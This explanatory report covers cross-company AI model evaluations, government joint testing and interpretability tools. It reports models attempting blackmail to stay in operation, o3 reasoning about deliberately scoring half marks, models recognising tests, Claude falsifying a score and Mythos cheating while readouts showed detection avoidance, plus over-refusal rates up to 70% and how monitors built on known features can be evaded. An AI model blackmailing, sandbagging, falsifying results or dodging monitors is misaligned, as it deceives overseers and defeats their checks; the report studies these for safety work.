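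OpenAI ran four kinds of test and included its own models for comparison. In one, testers hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to make the model reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In another, they disguised 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways each, for example by translating them or asking how people did such things in the past. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

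OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and decided that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord who despised old and disabled people wanted a respectable way to turn them down. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI had no commercial reason to defend a competitor's model, so its finding is some evidence that a rival can grade fairly.

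The third kind of test asked factual questions without letting the models browse the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 answered far more and got more of them right, but also more wrong. For the last kind, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research designed 13 situations that tempt an agent to misbehave and then lie about it. In one, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that would help it greatly. Across 100 runs of each situation, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least, and the two companies' models as groups showed almost no difference.

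Anthropic relied more on open-ended searches for bad behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, describes an automated investigator that tested each model in 50 sessions of about 100 turns each. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios, in which every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. On most measures o3 behaved better than Opus 4. But in simulations GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

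Both reports were favourable to o3. On two other points, someone who read only one of them would get the opposite impression from someone who read only the other:

| Question | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does o4-mini resist misuse as well as the Claude models? | At least as well | Much less well |
| Whose models refuse too often? | Anthropic's, on up to 70% of factual questions | OpenAI's o3, in about 4% of extreme cases, against under 1% for Sonnet 4 |

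It's possible that neither company made a mistake. OpenAI mostly disguised its forbidden requests, while Anthropic often made them openly, sometimes after standing instructions that gave the model broad permission. A model may recognize a disguised request as forbidden and still obey an instruction that gives permission. Declining to guess a stranger's date of birth is also a different behavior from declining a harmless request that looks dangerous.

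How the models were prompted also mattered. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that went against OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also used Claude models to summarise and score much of the material. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. OpenAI's API allows a "developer message" that Anthropic's lacks. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, but OpenAI left it out of the main comparison, where its non-reasoning models did worse.

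OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released in early August, was better at resisting misuse, less prone to invent facts and less *sycophantic*, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. However, the tests had finished only weeks before the release, and OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as generally in line with work already under way. Anthropic stressed that it had publicly released its testing materials, and the summary of its report mentions no change to Claude. The exchange is good evidence that rivals can test each other, but it gives little reason to think the testing makes either of them more careful.

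### Attempts to repeat it

The two companies came close to a second round in 2026, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives the terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and then lapsed for unknown reasons.

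Ehsan suggests some plausible obstacles. A tester could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (*distillation*). A competitor's written warning could also become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and it did harm. The second obstacle is difficult for supporters of mutual testing, because fear of being sued is much of the reason a company would act on the warning. As long as testing is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by not taking part.

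Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, wants companies to open their APIs to competitors before releasing a model. 李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that Musk would address the fear of distillation by keeping logs of what the testers do and auditing them. Musk also suggested making the testing tools open source.

A formal testing agreement is useful mainly for access that an ordinary customer can't get, such as to a model with its outer safeguards relaxed, or one that its developer could still decide not to release. Anyone can already buy access to a released model, and Anthropic has kept testing other developers' models without a formal exchange. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source auditing tool from October 2025, and a second version with results for newer frontier models. In July 2026 Anthropic added four case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example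 by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Governments testing the same model

A group of government institutes has worked since 2024 on the more basic problem of how testers in different countries can run the same test and get the same result. In a pilot that November, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They documented their methods so they could discuss how differences between them affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (a Singaporean toolkit, unrelated to the Chinese developer), and had to debug code together before they could analyse the results.

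The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* describes the second exercise, in early 2025. Members translated 6,000 prompts to test Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, ranging from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They also gave Mistral Large more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer tasks in which it worked as an agent. Both human annotators and an AI judge scored the multilingual answers, and the judge's reliability varied by language. The testers concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture, clearer guidelines for the annotators and more thorough checks of the judge's instructions.

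By July 2025 the network's members had moved on to testing AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the group is now called. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

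The institutes concentrated on testing methods rather than on ranking models, which probably made cooperation easier because no country's leading developer could be ranked last. They also belonged to friendly governments, and China's was not among them. Their work is therefore closer to the early seismologists' practice on earthquakes than to the inspection of a rival's bombs, but rivals could later use the methods it produces.

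Inspect is the best example. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released it as free software in 2024. A test written for Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, including any tools it uses, and a "scorer" that grades the results. These are largely the parts of an evaluation that two laboratories need to match. Inspect also logs each run in detail, so a second laboratory can see what the first one did. Anthropic built its auditing tool, Petri, on this government software. In Fujimura's terms, Inspect is becoming a standardised package, although users still choose their own tests and thresholds.

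### One score for every model

Rivals could also share a single figure in place of hundreds of test results. The research group Epoch AI calculates one, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, by combining many public benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

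score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should get 12%, a model at 150 should get 50%, and a model at 160 should get 73%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the model at 130 should get 50%, the model at 150 should get 88%, and the model at 160 should get 95%.

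Enough models have been tested on both benchmarks for Epoch to work out how much harder one is than the other. It can then compare two models that have no test in common. Rivals have some reason to trust the result, since Epoch doesn't sell a model and outsiders can redo the calculation from published scores.

The index supports claims about general capability, such as which models are ahead and how fast the frontier is moving, but not claims that a model is safe. Two models with the same index may perform very differently in biology, and the index doesn't measure whether a model lies or helps criminals. If the underlying scores come from poorly documented tests, the index has the same faults.

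### When a score can't be taken at face value

**Models may recognise tests.** OpenAI found that both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes concluded that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic has since reported that this awareness affects how some of its newer models behave. This can put models in the wrong safety order as well as making them all look safer. Suppose two models would each misbehave 10% of the time in real use and 2% of the time when they recognise a test. If one recognises half the tests and the other a tenth of them, they will misbehave in 6% and 9.2% of the tests. A reader would call the first model safer, even though both misbehave equally often in real use.

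Capability tests have a related weakness. When OpenAI's testers led o3 to believe that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored high, it reasoned about getting exactly half the answers right.

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. Anthropic added countermeasures to the second version of Petri, and in March 2026 it published a measure of how easy it is to distinguish its audits from real use. It also tried giving the auditor real resources from deployment. Greater realism helps, but testers have to keep up as models improve, and a competitor knows less about the developer's real customers than the developer does. Results about a model's internals might reveal an unexpressed awareness of being tested, if the tester can access them.

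**Public tests leak into training data.** If a model has seen the answers, its score partly measures memory. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote a new set of school arithmetic problems to match a popular public one. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, though many frontier models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. Musk similarly complains about developers who tune their models to particular benchmarks, and expects that a variety of testers would make this harder.

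The usual answer is to keep some questions private, but a tester who sends them through a rival's API reveals them to that rival. The promise not to keep data is therefore one of the more important terms in the abandoned agreement. Open-weight models avoid the problem because testers can run them on their own machines.

A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may also reveal which steps matter. One remedy is to test related knowledge instead, as Nathaniel Li and colleagues did in 2024 with a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, from which they had removed the most sensitive material. But a model that answers such questions well may still be useless in a laboratory. The alternative is for a trusted institute to keep the dangerous questions private, run them on every developer's models and publish only the scores. Rivals then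 learn less about why a model scored as it did, so they depend more on the institute's competence.

**An alarming result can be good advertising.** The policy writer Anton Leicht has raised this objection. A company that announces that its model is dangerously good at hacking also implies that the model is good at programming, and investors may care more about the programming ability. It helps if a competitor runs the evaluation, since a competitor has no wish to advertise the model.

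But a competitor would rather publicise the other model's lies than its abilities, and governments can behave the same way. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security, and the Commerce Secretary presented this as proof that American AI dominates. Even if such a report is accurate, the tested party will hesitate to help with the next one. Paid evaluators have the opposite incentive, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes widespread questions about the field's independence.

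Two companies that test each other might also go easy on each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other's models and raise the cost of entry for smaller developers without making anything much safer. Publishing the tests and logs is the best protection against both kinds of bias, because a third party can then rerun the tests.

### From a score to a decision

Even if two rivals overcome all this and accept the same number, they may still disagree about what it means. One of OpenAI's tests told models to speak only in poems, then gave them a user whose friend might be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the verse and gave plain medical advice. They all failed under the scoring rule, but OpenAI rightly regarded this as good behaviour.

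The refusals in the factual tests are a less obvious case. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, and differed mainly in how often they answered. Imagine a cautious model that answers 30 questions out of 100 and a bold one that answers 90, each getting half of its answers right. If a right answer is worth 1 point, the better model depends on the penalty for a wrong one:

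| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 points | −15 | −45 |

Two companies can agree on every answer in the test and still have no reason to agree on which model to release. A company that sells to hospitals, for example, might prefer a more cautious model than a company that sells a quiz game.

With dangerous capabilities, the companies' interests diverge as well as their values. Two developers could agree that a model solves 56% of the laboratory problems and still disagree about delaying its release, because the delay would lose money for the model's owner and benefit its competitor. Better measurement won't resolve that disagreement. Developers could settle the rule in advance, as governments did in the acid rain talks, by agreeing on thresholds and responses before anyone knows whose model will reach them first. Once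 they know, each will favour the threshold that suits its own interests.

### Evaluations under the six conditions

Evaluations are easy to use independently, since any laboratory can run a published test with free software for its own purposes. They are also easier to check than system cards, because a competitor can repeat a published test on any released model, although it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

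A score reveals little about how a model works, so companies can share scores with little risk. Sharing a test or access to a model is riskier, because the test may leak and the tester may copy the model's abilities. Audited logs and a ban on keeping data would reduce these risks, though each company would have to trust the other to comply.

It is less clear that each party gains. In 2025 both companies got a new assessment of their own models and some good publicity, and gave up little in return. The failed agreement suggests that the trade-off looks less favorable once lawyers consider the liability. A company that expects its model to do badly has the least reason to join, even though that model most needs testing.

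Penalties are weaker still. A developer could recognise a rival's account and supply a better-behaved version of the model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Testers would be more likely to catch this if they also bought access under another name and compared the answers, but nobody has set a penalty for it in a voluntary exchange.

The British institute already maintains Inspect, but no organisation is responsible for the cross-company tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body that might take on that role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as self-regulatory and modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google,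 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it took over the tests, smaller developers and Chinese ones would have to decide whether to trust tests with rules written by three of their strongest competitors.

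## What interpretability research produces and what rivals already exchange

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so even a competitor's test can mislead. Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model instead. Since 2024, researchers at Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and other competing developers have given away many of their tools for doing this, and some have built tools together. Nearly all of these tools are ready to use only on models that anyone can download. Outsiders still learn about the insides of the strongest closed models mainly from what the developers write.

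### From activity to a label

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. This list is the model's activity at that point. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 billion parameters, uses lists of 4,096 numbers. A hypothetical simpler model might use only two, such as 3.1 and 3.9 for a certain word.

The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher who wants to detect Chinese text collects passages in Chinese and in other languages, records the model's activity on all of them, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Suppose the formula adds half the first number to the second, and any total above 4 counts as Chinese. Here the total is 1.55 + 3.9 = 5.45, so the probe classifies the word as Chinese. Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and needs labelled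 examples of it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how it encodes the activity as a list of features, decodes the list back into activity, and learns from the error. In slightly simplified notation, the encoding step is

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

where *x* is the activity, *E* is a table of learned numbers that measures how well the activity matches each feature, and *b* is an adjustment. The function σ sets weak matches to zero, so the list *f* contains mostly zeros and the strengths of a few features. The decoding step is

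*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

where *D* holds the direction that belongs to each feature, *c* is another adjustment, and *x̂* is the reconstructed activity. Training changes all the learned numbers to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty, λ.

In this example, the dictionary for the two-number model has three features, and both adjustments are zero. Multiplying each number in the activity by the corresponding number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives that feature's match. The function σ removes any match below 4.

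| Feature | Direction | Match with (3.1, 3.9) | Strength after σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.9 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 4.98 |

Only feature 3 is left. Decoding it gives 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the total is 0.12. Features 1 and 2 together could reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the penalty for two active features would be 0.2, so training favours the single feature that nearly fits.

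At this stage the feature has a number but no label. To label it, researchers collect the passages on which it is strongest and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. If nearly all of them are in Chinese, the label is "Chinese text". Researchers can then test the label by subtracting the feature from the activity, which here leaves about (0.11, −0.08), and checking whether the model stops writing Chinese.

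Alibaba's Qwen team did this with a real model in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The model had included Chinese in its reply to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by strength, found a highly active Chinese-language feature, number 6159, and suppressed it. The reply then stayed in English. The dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model have about 65,000 features per layer, of which at most 50 or 100 can be active at once.

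### Tracing a circuit

A feature shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model reaches an answer. To trace a circuit, researchers use a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a processing step's output from that step's input. If they hold fixed the way the model moves information between words, they can calculate one transcoder feature's direct effect on a later one by multiplying the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the later feature. The strongest connections form a map of the model's steps, called an *attribution graph*.

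Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with "capital" to get Austin. When researchers suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered Albany, the capital of New York. When they suppressed "capital", it answered Texas, and when they added a California feature, it answered Sacramento. Lin calls this strong evidence for the proposed circuit but not proof.

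Two methods from 2026 turn a model's internal activity directly into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which finds the pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to say a given word later. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readout, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a method that produces whole passages of text explaining the activity.

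### What a company can hand over

A company can choose how much of this work to reveal. The options below are ordered from least to most revealing.

| Handed over | What the recipient can do | What it can check | What the giver risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Look for the same thing in its own models | Whether the argument makes sense | Bad publicity, and hints about its methods |
| Analysis code | Run the method on any model whose weights it has | Whether the method works there | Its lead in research |
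| Feature dictionary for an open-weight model | Search, label and alter features without training a dictionary | Claims about that model | The cost of making it, and misuse of the open model |
| Queries to a closed model's internals | Get readouts for prompts of its choice | Particular claims about the closed model, if the answers are honest | Exposing its monitoring and helping imitators |
| Weights | Run, study and retrain the model | Almost any claim about the finished model | The product itself |

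A rival can use code and a dictionary to confirm that a method works. To check what the developer has reported about its own closed model, the rival also needs that model's weights or the ability to query it.

If Google could send Anthropic 1,000 prompts and get back a test-awareness score for each, it could check whether Anthropic's published examples were typical. But Anthropic would be running the instrument and could return false scores. Google would also learn from the scores which prompts set off Anthropic's monitors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that if safety monitors rely on publicly known features, attackers may be able to write inputs that don't activate them.

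No major developer appears to have given a competitor this kind of access. The nearest thing may be a public viewer where people can explore circuit graphs from Anthropic's closed Haiku model alongside graphs from Google's Gemma, according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Anthropic open-sources AI thought-tracing microscope tool for graphing internal layers and meanings*. Visitors can generate new graphs for open-weight models, but for Haiku they can only view the graphs Anthropic has supplied.

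### Dictionaries, code and joint papers

Google released the first *Gemma Scope* in August 2024, with dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and anyone may reuse it if they credit Google. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had already given lower priority to basic research on such tools but hoped others would find them useful.

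Chinese researchers have released dictionaries too. In 2024 Zhengfu He and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, published Llama Scope, a set for a model made by the American company Meta. In 2026 Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, 14 groups of dictionaries for seven of its own models. Its terms are less permissive than Google's. Under Qwen's model card, users may use the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities only for scientific research, and the owner has the final say on how to interpret that rule.

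People can combine these releases without asking the companies to cooperate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) used models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Its transcoders came from Google, the Llama Scope group and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, who had trained some for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Most were under standard open licences, and one set required only its author's permission.

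Anthropic has mostly shared methods. In May 2025, its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced that anyone could generate attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the code, and the graphs for Gemma relied on Google's transcoders. In August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. For one part of it, four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder.

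The best-known joint paper of 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), was about what models write rather than their internal activity. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and people can read this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. The paper called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Developers could lose it by changing how they reward models in training, or by building models that reason in numbers instead of words.

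A joint position requires much less from a company than a joint experiment, and these researchers signed as individuals, without binding their employers. But others could turn the position into something measurable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) supplied a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade another's reasoning. The grader judges whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Two rivals could use the same prompt privately and compare only the scores.

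### Anthropic's method, Google's researcher and a Chinese model

In 2026, before publishing the Jacobian lens method, Anthropic sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and asked him for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) reports that he and two junior researchers reproduced the core claims on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. They couldn't have used Claude, but both companies could examine Qwen, which neither owned.

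They also found that one of the whole Chinese phrases in Qwen's vocabulary, meaning "what does it mean", appeared in the readouts when the model processed ambiguous sentences. Suppressing it and three similar phrases made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda treats this result as preliminary, but the exchange gave his team a new finding of its own to pursue as well as a chance to check Anthropic's work.

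Nanda's team copied the method easily. They used only 25 prompts, where Anthropic had averaged across 1,000, and a coding agent, given the paper, did most of the work well. A company that publishes a detailed description of a method may therefore soon be giving away a working tool, even if it doesn't release the code.

Nanda wanted to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models, which would change how a rival examines its own products. He expected it to suggest explanations for odd behaviour rather than confirm them, and to raise many false alarms. If Google adopted it, Anthropic would improve a competitor's audits without learning anything about Gemini or revealing Claude's weights. Nanda's review is evidence that he intended to try the lens, but not that it has affected a release.

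### A repository with a package in it

Neuronpedia, a platform built by Decode Research, is the obvious *repository* in Star and Griesemer's sense. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it became open source in March 2025, with four terabytes of data. It has since added tools from Anthropic and dictionaries from Google, and its *Qwen Scope* page adds Alibaba's dictionaries. By June 2026 visitors could browse more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, in 37 models. A researcher at one company can take a feature from this collection without telling anyone how they will use it, just as a biologist could take a skin from the museum's drawers.

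The dictionaries are closer to Fujimura's *standardised package*. The technique comes with a theory that a model's activity is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions, and anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder adopts at least a working version of that theory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes loading dictionaries from both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope through one library, SAELens. But the package is still incomplete. SAELens couldn't yet load Google's transcoders, so the researchers had to pick out the files by hand.

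There are traces of a *pidgin* as well. The Qwen team calls the learned directions "features" and in one place compares them to micro-capabilities. McDougall and colleagues call them "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts a model may actually use. Both teams can agree that direction 6159 was active on a certain word, a thin description in Galison's sense, without agreeing on what that direction is. But interpretability researchers at rival companies hardly need a new language, because they have similar training and read the same papers, and their views differ less than their employers' interests do.

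Anthropic and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache differed more widely. Anthropic had compared the patterns it found with its lens to a *global workspace*, which in the neuroscientists' theory of consciousness is a small channel that makes information available throughout the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether the patterns switch on suddenly, as the theory predicts for brains. Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment with ambiguous evidence, in which the readout settled abruptly on one interpretation. Nanda accepted that the patterns store intermediate steps of reasoning but declined to judge the comparison with the brain. Three parties with different interests in the result could therefore work on the same measurements, as geometers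 and physicists had with the count of curves.

### What stays in prose

The models that rivals can all examine are much smaller than the ones they worry about most. Gemma Scope 2 covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-Scope up to 35 billion. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) page offers Anthropic's method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 is 40 times larger than that Llama model. Size alone may not be the main obstacle, since Nanda's team tried the Jacobian lens on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and it seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check the result very thoroughly. This took about an hour on eight powerful chips.

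For closed models, a rival has to rely on the developer's account. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the readouts were about how to avoid detection. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model falsified a performance score, and the Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic released code for both methods and demonstrations on open models, but not the means to repeat these readouts on Claude.

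Some of the prose is deliberately informal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its notes like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting. The notes let competitors hear about promising ideas early and probably save everyone some wasted effort. But competitors reading about Claude's internals cannot ask to see the data, as a colleague at a lab meeting usually can.

The open models are therefore useful mainly for testing instruments, as the seismologists used earthquakes to test theirs. If a lens gives sensible results on Qwen, a rival has more reason to believe it could work on Claude. But the rival still can't tell whether Anthropic used it carefully or left out the worst-looking readings.

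### Can interpretability speed up AI development?

Someone who understands how a model works may also be able to build a better one. This worry predates most of the released tools. *Induction heads* are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Their discovery helped inspire two new designs for language models, H3 and Hyena. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that these designs probably wouldn't hasten advanced AI much, but took them as a reason to worry more about publishing. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* concluded that researchers should decide case by case whether to publish.

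Qwen-Scope provides more direct evidence, because Alibaba promotes it as a way to improve models. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud says interpretability can be one of the "core engines driving model evolution". In one experiment, the Qwen team penalised Chinese-language features during training. A small model then wrongly switched to Chinese in 0.22% of replies, down from 0.81%, and a larger model did so in 0.66%, down from 0.96%. Scores on general benchmarks rose in some cases and fell in others, so the method did not clearly make the models more capable overall.

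In another experiment, the team looked for safety-related features that the existing training data rarely or never activated, then wrote examples to activate them. The accuracy below is the average of how often the model resisted harmful requests and how often it answered harmless ones.

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
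| 8,000 existing | 22% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 aimed at features | 24% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the team nearly matched the result for 120,000, which is the basis for Alibaba's claim of a roughly fifteenfold gain in data efficiency. But compared with 8,000 existing examples, the whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model complied with harmful ones slightly more often. Customers would notice the improvement, and a developer could use the same technique to fill gaps in other abilities, so it is hard to call this purely safety work.

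Other methods seem to offer developers less. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a circuit-tracing method that needs a model's weights and does not improve what the model can generate. Someone might use it to remove an open model's safeguards, but ordinary retraining does that more simply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety mechanisms when the danger warrants it, but rejects restrictions on the field as a whole.

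The evidence so far suggests that interpretability research modestly improves capabilities as a side effect. Alibaba's gains are real but narrow, and they come from models far below the frontier. Published results may understate the effect, because a developer that found a much larger gain in its own best model would have good reason not to publish it.

A company may fear that a shared tool will help its competitor catch up, and public release reduces this fear if everyone can use the tool equally well. A separate worry is that a tool that speeds up every company equally still leaves the world with less time to prepare for more powerful models. Companies could respond by sharing tools for reading a model and withholding the methods for training it. This separation is difficult to maintain because a readout can quickly become a training target. Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens already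 includes a way to train what appears in the lens.

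## Whether rivals can agree on what an interpretability result shows

Two developers looking at the same readout may disagree about what it shows. When Alibaba's Qwen team blamed feature 6159 for unwanted Chinese text in a model's reply, it made three claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. The *measurement* was that the feature was highly active while the model replied. The *label* was that the feature represents the Chinese language. The *causal claim* was that suppressing the feature kept the reply in English.

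A distrustful rival that has the model's weights, the dictionary and the text can repeat the measurement, because the calculation is only arithmetic. It can also suppress the feature and see what happens. The feature's label is harder to check because it depends on how somebody read a set of examples. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed pairs of related features. One feature was active on "state", and its partner was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". An explanation like "references to 'state'" fitted the first feature well. An expert noticed only by reading the two side by side that the partner seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which is not a very meaningful concept.

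Features can get plausible labels even when the model has learned nothing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of the language model GPT-2 with random weights, and the automatic labels for the resulting features could still score well.

### Two dictionaries for one model

The measurement has a weakness too, because direction 6159 comes from Alibaba's dictionary, and a lab that trained its own dictionary on the same model might never find it.

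Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of a small open model, Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only the random numbers at the start of training differed. They then paired each of the roughly 33,000 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other.

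They judged similarity by the *cosine* of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions of length 1, this means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. Suppose laboratory A's features are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and laboratory B's are (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0.48, 0.6, 0.64). The cosines are:

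| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

There are six ways to pair them. The best matches A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 2.36. Paulo and Belrose count a pair as shared only if its cosine is at least 0.7, so A2 and B3 don't qualify. They also match the encoder directions, which determine when a feature becomes active, and a pair must pass both tests. If the encoder directions of A3 and B1 had a cosine of 0.5, the laboratories would share one feature out of three.

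By this rule, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries for the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels, so a laboratory with one dictionary is probably missing features it would find informative. Other researchers have adopted the matching rule, for example in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), so there is at least some agreement on how to measure the differences between dictionaries.

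Laboratories may also choose dictionaries of different sizes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the effect with circles, squares and triangles that can be red, green or blue. A small dictionary might have six features, three for the shapes and three for the colours, and use two to describe each object. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one per object. The training penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution because it uses fewer features at a time, even though a feature such as "blue square" only combines two that the small dictionary already has.

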